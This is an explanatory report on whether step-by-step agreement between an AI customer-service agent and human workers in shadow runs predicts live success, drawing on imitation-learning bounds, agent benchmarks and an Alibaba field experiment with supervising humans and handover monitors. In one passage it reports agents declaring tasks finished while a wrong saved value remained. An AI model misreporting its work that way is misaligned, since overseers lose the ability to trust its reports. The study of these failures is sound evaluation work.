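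With ε at 2%, the bound allows an extra cost of 8 over 20 steps. Over 50 steps it allows 50, which is as bad as every step going wrong. The actual extra cost may be lower, but some tasks do show quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. By the formula given there, a program that errs 2% of the time when given the correct previous item can make an average of 3.3 mistakes over 20 steps, and 14.6 over 50, when it has to use its own output.

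Their remedy is a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a program on the expert's records and then lets the program act. The expert labels each state the program reaches with the action they would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to the training data, trains a new program and repeats the process. The aim is a program with a low error rate in the states it creates itself, for which a better bound holds:

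J(agent) ≤ J(human) + uTε

Letting the agent handle all T steps of a case adds at most uTε to its cost, where ε is the rate at which the agent disagrees with the human in the states the agent itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add if the human takes over immediately afterwards. This follows from starting with a case that the human handles throughout and handing the agent one more step at a time. Each handover changes one action, and it adds at most u, only if the agent disagrees with the human at that step. After T handovers, the agent is handling the whole case.

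If the human could repair any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with T. With u at 3 and ε at 2%, the bound over 50 steps is 3 instead of 50. A wrong delivery date might be this easy to repair, since a correcting message is enough. If one mistake can spoil everything that follows, such as sending money to a stranger's account, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

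DAgger's guarantee also requires an expert to label the new states, a strongly convex training loss, and a number of training rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. The guarantee's ε is only as low as the best available program can achieve on the states collected.

The shop can't use its shadow result in the second bound, because a shadow run measures disagreement in states the workers reached. To use that bound, the shop would need workers to judge the agent's actions in states the agent reached, so it would have to let the agent act somewhere, if only in a simulation.

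### When the quadratic penalty disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that learning from an expert's records doesn't always carry a quadratic penalty. The result assumes that the program learns by maximising the probability it gives to the expert's recorded actions, as language models do with text. It also assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the set of programs considered includes an exact copy of the expert, and that one set of parameters serves every step. The shortfall is then at most proportional to R/n, where n is the number of recorded cases and R is the range of possible total payoffs. If payoffs arrive at every step, this limit grows linearly with the length of the task. If the total payoff has a fixed range, the limit doesn't depend on the task's length.

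Their experiments partly matched this. The shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

The penalty returns when there are payoffs at every step and each step has its own parameters, or when the expert's choices are partly random. It can also return when no available program can copy the expert exactly. Shop workers vary in what they do, which doesn't fit the conditions for avoiding the penalty. Neither does using a general language model that nobody trained on the workers' records, as a shop often would.

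One step of the proof is still useful to the shop because it applies to any two policies. Foster and colleagues consider the chance that the agent and the expert disagree at least once in a whole case. Up to the first disagreement, the two histories are identical, so this chance is the same whether the expert or the agent is acting. A shadow run can therefore measure it. The agent's live shortfall is at most R times this chance. If the results of a case can differ by at most £100, and the agent matches the worker from start to finish in 97% of cases, its average live result is at most £3 worse than the worker's.

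The limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful. If each step independently has a 98% chance of agreement, about a third of 20-step cases contain at least one disagreement, and the agent's result could be up to £33 worse. Differences in wording also count as disagreements if they could affect the customer's reply.

### Mistakes in a model's own history

These bounds cover the worst case after a first mistake. Sinha and colleagues measured how language models behave in practice. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

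Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out intermediate reasoning ("thinking") before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns. The accuracy of individual turns also declined. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not by itself make later turns count as wrong.

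To test whether the length of the history was the only problem, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, three models of over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell consistently as the share of planted errors rose, so length was not the only problem. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it arises because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after many errors another error is a likely continuation.

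Turning on thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Showing non-thinking models only the most recent turns also helped, but the task was to keep a running total, which needs nothing older than the last turn. A customer service agent with the same restriction might lose the record of which product the customer bought. Asking models to recheck their earlier work was less effective. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of space for text, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made mistakes in the checking itself.

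Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agent runs on more realistic tasks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. The figures are rough because whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

A follow-up from October 2026, Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested what happens after a single planted error. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of records and numbered each one. With its history unaltered, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in that history by 10, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within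 two steps.

In another experiment, irrelevant text before each message kept disrupting the count, and a single reminder from Serval after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs, 5 never returned to the true count, and 4 returned to it for at least five steps but later lost it again. This was one small model doing a trivial task, and the reminders came from an experimenter who knew the answer. But the worker's history gives an agent similar help before every step of a shadow run.

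### Wrong turns in conversation

In customer service, the mistake is often a wrong assumption about what the customer wants. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Over more than 200,000 conversations, performance averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

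The rewording explains little of this, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list. In conversation, they tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers after the missing facts had arrived. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list alone and 59.1 in conversation. When the user ended the conversation by restating every piece, GPT-4o had the same information as in the list, but with its own earlier replies still in view it scored 76.6, about 14 points lower than with the list alone.

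Thinking did not help the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which lost about as much performance as the others. This is compatible with the running-sum result, because in that task a model could ignore its old answers and add the next number, whereas in conversation it has to detect that an earlier assumption no longer fits. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

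Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In September 2026, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* found a loss in all five models it tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.137 for Luna, 0.164 for Grok, 0.211 for DeepSeek and 0.224 for Qwen.

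*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this explanation and attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models understand, rather than to a basic lack of ability. It reports a much smaller loss when a second component rewrites unclear messages as explicit instructions. If that is right, a shop could fix part of the problem without waiting for better models.

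### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Damage to a file or database lasts even if the model makes no further mistakes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had 19 models repeatedly edit documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. A steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction would produce the same total, but the actual errors were rare and severe. A test that supplied a clean document each time would therefore find nothing wrong with most edits.

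*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined recovery from errors in newer models. In one test, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers froze 319 of these tasks after an agent had saved a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point. The researchers scored the next two or three entries that still needed a correct value, usually including the entry with the saved error.

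| What the model saw | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| The original history and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original history and a note giving the mistake and the correct value | 66% |
| A history altered to show the correct value as already saved, with the wrong one still in the grid | 44% |

Most runs used up their limit of 24 steps, so these aren't general recovery rates. But the models clearly repaired more mistakes when something outside their own work pointed to them, and most of the gain came at the entry that the note named. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research, that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but often can once they know where the error is. In a live case, an annoyed customer might provide that feedback. Without it, errors can easily go unnoticed.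 Of 1,074 earlier runs that the agents had declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the agent's own history confirmed as saved.

In a second test, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a database change had happened and whether the message to the agent reported success or failure. When the change had not happened, a false report of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it had happened, a false report of failure could lead the agent to repeat it, which for a refund would mean paying the customer twice. In tasks where the change added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

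A shadow run can create the mismatch that lowered completion to 28% if it lets the agent continue from its own actions and invents success messages for them. For example, if the agent receives a false confirmation of a refund and then looks up the real order, it will find no refund.

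## Does step-by-step agreement with humans predict success when the agent acts?

Step agreement is the share of steps at which the agent proposes the action the human took, given the human's history up to that step. It is the easiest score to get from a shadow run. Research on agents that operate phone apps and websites suggests that agents with higher agreement usually do better live when the agents being compared are of the same kind and differ widely in ability. Step agreement is much less reliable for choosing between two good agents built in different ways, and it poorly predicts how many cases either will complete.

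This evidence is only analogous to a comparison of shadow and live performance. Researchers score a system on recorded human demonstrations, then let the same system act on a real or simulated device. No customer takes part, many of the tasks have only about five steps, and the back button undoes many wrong taps, while a refund to the wrong person is harder to reverse. But the score on recordings is calculated the same way a shop would calculate step agreement.

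### Two ways to score an app agent

In *open-loop* evaluation, which app researchers call offline, the agent receives an instruction, a recorded screenshot and the human's earlier actions, and proposes the next action. A click counts as correct if it lands on the button the human pressed, and typed text must match the human's exactly or closely. The next screenshot comes from the human's recording, whatever the agent proposes. A task usually counts as an offline success only if every step matches.

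In *closed-loop* evaluation, also called online evaluation, the agent operates the device and each action determines the next screen. A program checks the final state, or a person or language model judges the whole run. AndroidWorld, a common test of this kind, has 116 tasks in 20 real apps.

In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both methods on popular Chinese phone apps. Their recordings contain 545 steps from 109 tasks, an average of five per task.

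| Agent | Step agreement | Offline task success | Online task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 22.4% | not reported |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 32.8% | not reported |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Offline task success is close to step agreement raised to the fifth power. UItron-72B's step agreement is 84.1%, which gives an estimate of 42%, and its measured task success is 47.4%. Small differences in step agreement therefore become large differences in task success. UItron-72B leads UI-TARS-72B by 3.6 points on step agreement and 14.6 points on task success.

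All three agents tested both ways succeeded more often online than offline. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to go back and correct a wrong step online, whereas in offline scoring one wrong step makes the whole task count as failed.

The offline and online results in the table are less comparable than they appear. The online test used only 86 of the 109 tasks, because automatic logins could fail in the rest, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had finished. The UItron models tested online had also had reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the versions tested offline had not. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the only agent without this difference in training, and its success rose from 29.3% to 38.9%.

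### Good routes that the human did not take

Recovery is one reason for the higher online scores. Another is that most tasks can be done in several ways, and a recording contains only one. An agent can find a hotel by typing in a search box or by browsing a list of cities, but if the human in the recording typed, offline scoring counts browsing as an error.

Some early web agents succeeded more often when acting online than offline evaluation indicated. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent's success rate was 12% offline and 36% online. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) found a similar gap on 90 tasks, with a person watching each run and judging whether the agent had succeeded. It attributes the gap to valid plans that differed from the recorded one.

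The scoring method also changed which model ranked higher. GPT-4 matched the recorded steps much less often than FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on such recordings, but its task completion rate online was 4.4 percentage points higher. Training on recordings teaches a model the habits of the people who made them, which raises its agreement score even where other actions would have worked as well.

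The survey describes offline task success as a lower bound on true success, because an agent that matches the human at every step follows the human's route to the end, and other routes can only add successes. This holds if the human succeeded, the agent makes the same choices again, and the website responds as it did before. For a shop, the agent would also have to match the wording of messages wherever wording affects the customer's reply.

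Agreeing with humans step by step does not guarantee that an agent will complete tasks. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that UI-TARS-1.5-7B chose the right type of action, such as a click or a scroll, at 77.4% of recorded steps but completed only 32.8% of AndroidWorld tasks. The recordings came from a different set of tasks, and choosing the right type of action is easier than choosing the right button. Even so, using 77.4% to forecast the share of tasks completed would have greatly overestimated it.

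### How the score can rise while success falls

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the problem *partial verifiability* in *GUI-Libra*. Each state has a set of *valid* actions, meaning those that correctly advance the task, and the recording contains one of them, the *demonstrated* action. An agent's proposal is certainly valid if it matches the demonstrated action, but if it differs, the recording doesn't show whether it is valid.

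The offline score M is the average probability that the agent takes the demonstrated action in the recorded states. The agent takes a different valid action with average probability η. Its average probability of taking any valid action in those states is therefore M + η, but the test measures only M.

Their counterexample has one decision with three possible actions. In the shop, the worker might have sent a replacement kettle. Asking for a photo would also have been valid, but rejecting the complaint would have been wrong.

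| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a replacement, as the worker did | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Asks for a photo (valid, but earns no credit) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Rejects the complaint (invalid) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Offline score, M | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| True success, M + η | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The second agent scores twice as high offline but is wrong five times as often. Errors cannot build up, because there is only one step. The ranking is wrong only because η fell from 0.7 to 0.1 and the test did not detect the change.

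For longer tasks, Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on success. With T steps,

success ≥ 1 − T × C × (1 − M − η)

The last bracket is the chance of an invalid action in a recorded state. Multiplying it by C gives an upper limit on that chance in the states the agent would reach at each step. C is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often the agent is in a state at that step to how often that state appears in the recordings. Adding this limit over T steps gives an upper limit on the chance that the agent fails the task. The proof assumes that a task fails only if at least one action was invalid, and that the recordings cover every state the agent reaches.

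The bound is weak for conversations. If the state includes the whole history, each state can occur at only one step. When all cases have T steps, opening states make up 1/T of the recorded states but all of the agent's states at the first step, so C is at least T. The failure rate the bound allows therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, as in the imitation-learning bound. If the agent proposes invalid actions at 1% of recorded steps, the highest success rate the bound can guarantee on a five-step task is 75%. At 4%, it guarantees nothing. An agreement score of 84% is compatible with either error rate, because the agent's actions in the other 16% of steps could be almost all valid or mostly invalid.

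Yang and colleagues also assume that the human's action is always valid. They found wrong action types or screen coordinates in about 20% of the steps in AndroidControl, a standard set of phone recordings, and had to filter those steps out of their test. Shop workers make mistakes too, and an agent gains a point for copying a mistake and loses one for avoiding it.

### How closely the two scores move together

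Yang and colleagues took saved versions of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters from successive points in training. They scored each version on recorded phone tasks and on AndroidWorld. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

The correlation depended on the training method. It was 0.89 in runs that penalised the model for moving away from its starting version, which had learned from human demonstrations, and 0.63 in runs without the penalty. This fits the theory, since η and C have less room to change when a model stays close to human behaviour. Without the penalty, the reward for matching the training demonstrations kept rising while scores on separate recordings and on AndroidWorld got worse. A shop that tunes its agent to agree with past workers should therefore measure agreement on cases it did not use for tuning.

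Saved versions of the same two models are a favourable case, because they differ less in style than agents from different companies. Yang and colleagues also give step agreement and AndroidWorld success for 17 systems. The correlation across all 17, calculated from those figures, is about 0.84, but much of that comes from weak systems that did badly on both tests. Among the 11 systems with agreement above 50%, the correlation is about 0.41.

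Four of those systems illustrate the problem. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 used a second model to locate buttons on the screen, while the two GUI-Libra models had been trained on human recordings, including AndroidControl.

| System | Step agreement on AndroidControl | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| GUI-Libra-7B | 59.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 48.7% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |

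In both pairs, the model trained on recordings agreed with the humans more often but completed fewer tasks. GPT-4 and FLAN-T5-XL had shown the same pattern two years earlier. A shop would face this pattern when comparing a model trained on its own workers' cases with a general model from an AI company.

Agreement can also mislead people choosing an agent's settings. When Yang and colleagues trained and ran their 3-billion-parameter model without written reasoning, its agreement with humans on phone recordings fell from 55.8% to 48.7%, and its success rate when acting in AndroidWorld fell from 25.2% to 12.2%. On web recordings, agreement rose slightly, from 42.7% to 43.4%. Someone relying on the web score alone might have left out the reasoning to save time and money.

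### Keeping the agent's own reasoning in the history

Part of the gap comes from the history the agent sees in an offline test. It contains the human's actions but not the reasoning the agent wrote when it proposed the same actions, so an agent that normally relies on its own notes has to continue without them.

In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose *semi-online evaluation* to deal with this. When the agent's action exactly matches the human's, the test keeps the agent's action and reasoning in the history. If it doesn't, the test inserts the human's step instead and continues along the recorded route.

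Suppose the kettle agent proposes a replacement, as the worker did, and notes that the customer needs it by Friday. An ordinary shadow run would discard that note before the next step, while a semi-online run would let the agent use it when proposing a delivery date. If the agent had asked for a photo instead, the semi-online run would discard both the request and the reasoning behind it.

Average step agreement rose for all eight models that Qu and colleagues list. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct went from 59.4% to 63.1%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only 0.05 points. In another experiment, with GUI-Owl-7B, agreement increased with the share of the history that came from the agent itself, and recent steps mattered more than early ones. The method mainly helped at steps where the agent's choice had varied between runs, and it made some previously stable choices slightly less stable.

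Qu and colleagues then compared the scores of six models with their success on AndroidWorld.

| Model | Offline agreement | Semi-online agreement | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
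| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

The rank correlation with AndroidWorld success rate was 0.66 for offline agreement and 0.77 for semi-online agreement. The whole improvement comes from two models swapping places. Offline agreement ranked Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking last, below a model with a quarter of its AndroidWorld success rate, and semi-online agreement reversed their order.

Even that improvement is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper the semi-online score of Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking is 54.8%, not 57.7%. With the lower figure, the two models would stay in their offline order and the rank correlation would remain 0.66. Both methods also ranked UI-Venus-Navi-72B first although it came third on AndroidWorld, but the top three were only 1.1 points apart there, so that error would matter little.

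Semi-online evaluation still assumes that the agent stays on the human's route. It gives no credit for other valid actions and never shows the agent a screen resulting from its own mistakes. Qu and colleagues regard it as an approximation, not a replacement for online tests. A shop could adopt it with little effort by saving the agent's notes during a shadow run, but it would first have to decide when the agent's message matches the human's. If it required identical wording, it would almost never keep the notes.

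### Errors in the online score

The online success scores used as ground truth in these comparisons also contain errors. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review the outcomes of 165 web tasks under six sets of test conditions. In the settings that used GPT-5.5, it checked for successful runs that the automatic scoring had marked as failures. It also cites earlier work in which rule-based checks missed completed tasks. A checker that requires one particular final page fails an agent that gets the right result on another page, much as offline scoring fails an agent that takes another route.

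Automatic judges can also be too lenient. Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge on one web test because GPT-4o had passed some wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge their online results, so lenient judging may account for some of the rise from 29.3% to 38.9%. But the two tests differ, and nobody has measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on the Chinese apps.

An agent's measured success rate can depend more on the choice of judge than on the differences between agents. On 300 tasks on live websites, GUI-Libra-8B's success rate was 19.3% when o4-mini judged the results and 36.7% when WebJudge-7B did. Test conditions have a similar effect. On AndroidWorld, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 16.5% of tasks in Yang and colleagues' set-up and 32.8% in Chen and colleagues' set-up. Yang and colleagues counted a task as complete only if the agent also declared that it had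 finished, and they allowed at most 20 steps.

Agreement and success are therefore comparable only within a single study, and even there a gap of a few points may come from the scoring. A shop has the same problem if it counts a case as resolved when the customer stops writing.

### Self-driving planners

Researchers on self-driving cars have compared the two kinds of test for longer. In their open-loop tests, a planner receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path for the next few seconds, and researchers compare that path with the one the human driver took. In closed-loop tests, usually in a simulator, the car follows the planner's path, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up.

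Tests on recordings typically overstate how well a planner drives, the opposite of the error in the early web tests, because small mistakes compound when the planner controls the car. A planner that steers slightly too far to the right looks nearly perfect on recordings, where each new frame shows the car back in its lane, but it can drift off the road in a closed-loop test.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained neural networks to drive from camera images and tested them both on recordings and in a simulator. Prediction error on the recordings did not always correlate with driving quality, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently. Choosing better recordings and a better error measure improved the correlation considerably.

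Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that predicting a human's path and driving well are misaligned tasks. The planner with the best open-loop results received only the centre line of the route as information about its surroundings, and nothing about other vehicles. Human drivers continue along the lane most of the time, so a planner can score well on average while missing the rare moments when it needs to brake. Measuring agreement may have the same weakness in customer service. If most steps are routine greetings and delivery dates, an agent can agree with workers at most steps and still mishandle the decisions about money.

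*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that tests recovery without a full simulator. It generates extra views of each scene in advance from real recordings, with the car in slightly different positions and at other angles and speeds. The planner has to respond to these views as well, and the views closest to where its own plan would have taken the car count most towards its score. These scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop simulator scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method.

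Both figures are high enough to be useful for ranking planners, though the standard of comparison was itself a simulator. A computer can also use the recording to draw the scene with the car half a metre further left. The shop's equivalent would be a customer's reply to a photo request that nobody sent, and the recording does not determine what that reply would be.

### Which way the error runs

Step-by-step agreement understates an agent's success when the agent takes good routes the workers did not take, and overstates it when the agent cannot recover from its own mistakes. If 20% of workers open by asking for a photo, an agent that always does so would match only those workers at that step, yet it might resolve nearly every case. An agent that seldom disagrees with workers can still fail most long cases if it never recovers from an error.

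Both errors can affect the same agent, so the shop can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The agent whose 12% became 36% online was working on websites where other routes were available and an observer could recognise success, so its result doesn't justify tripling the shop's own figure. In a task with one permitted procedure and irreversible payments, the shop might well need to lower its figure instead.

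Agreement is most likely to rank agents correctly under these conditions:

- The agents differ widely in ability, as the full set of 17 systems did.
- They have similar habits, as successive versions of one model do, so that each loses about the same amount of credit for valid alternatives.
- Tasks are short or mistakes are easy to repair, so that the agents spend little time in states the workers never reached.
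- The agents face the same cases, and the shop did not use those cases to train any of them.

Improvements to a single agent often meet these conditions. In GUI-Shepherd, Chen and colleagues added a second model that picked the best of several proposed actions at each step. This raised the agent's agreement with recorded action types by 4.3 points and its success rate on AndroidWorld by 5.1 points.

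The shop can also ask experienced workers to review the disagreements, so that agents get some credit for acceptable actions that differ from the workers' own. Suppose one agent agrees with workers at 80% of steps, and reviewers accept three quarters of its other proposals. Its share of acceptable actions is then 95%. A second agent agrees at 85% of steps, but reviewers accept only a third of its other proposals, so its share is 90% and it ranks below the first agent despite agreeing more often. This review gives an estimate of η, but only for states that the workers' own actions produced.

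## How do customers behave differently when the agent answers them?

In a shadow run, customers write every message to a human worker, so even experienced workers who review the agent's proposals are judging them against the behavior of customers who never dealt with the agent. Once the agent replies, customers respond to its wording instead of the worker's, and they may know or suspect that they are talking to a machine. Over weeks, they may also learn which requests it will grant.

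Workers' records could in principle show how customers respond to different wording, if workers sometimes wrote similar messages. They can't show the effect of facing a machine. Importance sampling assumes that customers respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it. If they respond differently to a machine, the weight for each step needs an extra factor,

P(s′ | s, a, agent) / P(s′ | s, a, human)

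and neither old records nor a shadow log contains the numerator. The guarantee for an agent that matches the worker throughout 97% of cases fails for the same reason. An agent could copy every word the workers wrote and still get different results. If customers learn, the numerator also changes over time, so even a live result can go out of date.

### New wording from a human

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which the wording changed but customers still dealt with a human. Alibaba randomly gave some service workers on Taobao, its main online marketplace, an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Workers could use, edit or ignore the drafts.

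When workers used the assistant, customers wrote shorter and simpler messages, more often sent brief replies of agreement, and uploaded fewer pictures. They continued to do this later in the chat, when the assistant no longer helped. Chats finished sooner and average ratings rose, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly.

The drop in pictures matters for the kettle agent, which relies on customers sending photos. It may have done no harm at Alibaba, where workers with a good draft perhaps needed fewer pictures. Workers also replied faster, so wording was not the only change.

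Customers may also change their request once they hear what the agent proposes. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, built a system that runs extra checks on difficult service cases. In the cases it selected, the difficulty arose more often during the conversation than in the opening request, for example when a customer switched to another item or payment method after the agent had proposed an action. Language models played the customers, so this doesn't show how often real customers change their requests.

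### The Alibaba agent experiment

In a later experiment on Taobao, an agent replied to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results. The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, so the agent is old by current standards. It covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise the agent and 345 to keep handling every chat themselves.

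The agent identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and applied the company's standard procedures. Alibaba let it handle only standardised issues, which made up 5.8% of chats. In the detailed analysis, more than half of the agent's chats were about payments. Only about an eighth were about after-sales problems such as the cracked kettle, although after-sales problems made up nearly half of all chats.

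A human supervisor oversaw each of the agent's chats and could take over at any time. Two monitoring programs also handed chats to the supervisor, one when the request went beyond what the agent could do and the other when the customer seemed frustrated.

Wang and colleagues compared how results changed for the two groups of workers after the agent's introduction.

| Effect of introducing the agent | All chats | Chats of the type the agent handled | Chats left to humans |
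|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −3.1% | −15.5% | −1.8% |
| Customer came back within 7 days | +0.3 points (not significant) | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.41 | +0.09 |

The agent made its chats faster, but customers liked them less. Only 17% of all chats received a rating, though this share was similar in both groups.

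Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had limited effects on repeat contact. The result for the agent's own chats is less reassuring, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +5.2 percentage points. When they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points. The agent may well have left more problems unsolved than the workers did.

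### Why late takeovers went badly

To see where the lower ratings came from, Wang and colleagues divided 11,069 of the agent's chats by how they ended. They paired each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |
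| Program handed over a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Program handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in before either program did | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |

The paper reports logarithmic coefficients as if they were percentages. Both tables show them converted to actual percentages. The conversion makes little difference except for large effects, such as the 48% reduction, which the paper reports as 64.6%.

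Workers could rescue a chat when the agent could not solve the problem. These technical takeovers came early, before customers had become very annoyed, and ratings were no lower than in chats that workers handled throughout. When the problem was the customer's frustration, the call for help usually came late in the chat, after several fruitless exchanges. Workers then sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical takeovers, and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. They showed about as much empathy in both kinds of takeover.

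Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they saw little chance of recovering the situation. They also report slower replies, but only by one second (21.0 seconds against 20.0), and the confidence intervals overlap. Customers who are already angry may also leave less to discuss. Supervisors who stepped in earlier got better results, which fits the view that timing matters, but the supervisors chose which chats to take over and may have picked easier ones.

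Randomisation doesn't prevent bias in these comparisons. Wang and colleagues matched chats on how they began, including the type of issue and the tone of the customer's first message. But a chat entered the frustrated group because of what happened later, while the human-handled chat it was matched with may have gone smoothly. This makes the agent's effect in that group look worse than it was.

In chats that the agent finished alone, the bias should favor the agent, because any chat that went visibly wrong would have moved to another group. Ratings for these chats still fell by 0.86 points, though repeat contact did not rise. Weighting each group's effect by its share of chats suggests that these chats account for about two thirds of the overall fall in ratings, so a shop that counted only complaints and takeovers would have missed most of the dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues attribute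 the lower ratings to the agent's communication style.

### Better service in chats the agent never touched

Ratings rose slightly in the chats left to humans, where workers who also supervised the agent could give more attention. These workers had about as many chats open at once as before, including the ones they supervised. But on average they switched away from each of their own chats 0.15 fewer times and spent six fewer seconds away from it.

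The gain of 0.09 points is small, but it applied to 94% of chats. Combined with the loss of 0.41 points on the other 6%, it implies an overall change of about +0.06 points, close to the estimate for all chats. Judging the agent only by its own conversations would therefore have made its effect on the business look worse than it was.

### What Alibaba could have learned from a shadow run

A shadow run could have identified some requests the agent couldn't handle, because customers make many of those requests whoever is answering. It could also have measured how quickly the agent produced replies. But it could not have produced any of the effects in the two tables. Nobody would have read the agent's messages, so no customer would have rated them or become frustrated by them, and no worker would have had to win back a customer the agent had angered. Workers would also still have had their full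 workload, so their other chats would not have benefited.

The experiment measured an agent under human supervision. People took over in 65% of its chats, including the 44% where human help kept ratings level. An agent working alone would have had to handle those chats itself, and its ratings might have been much lower.

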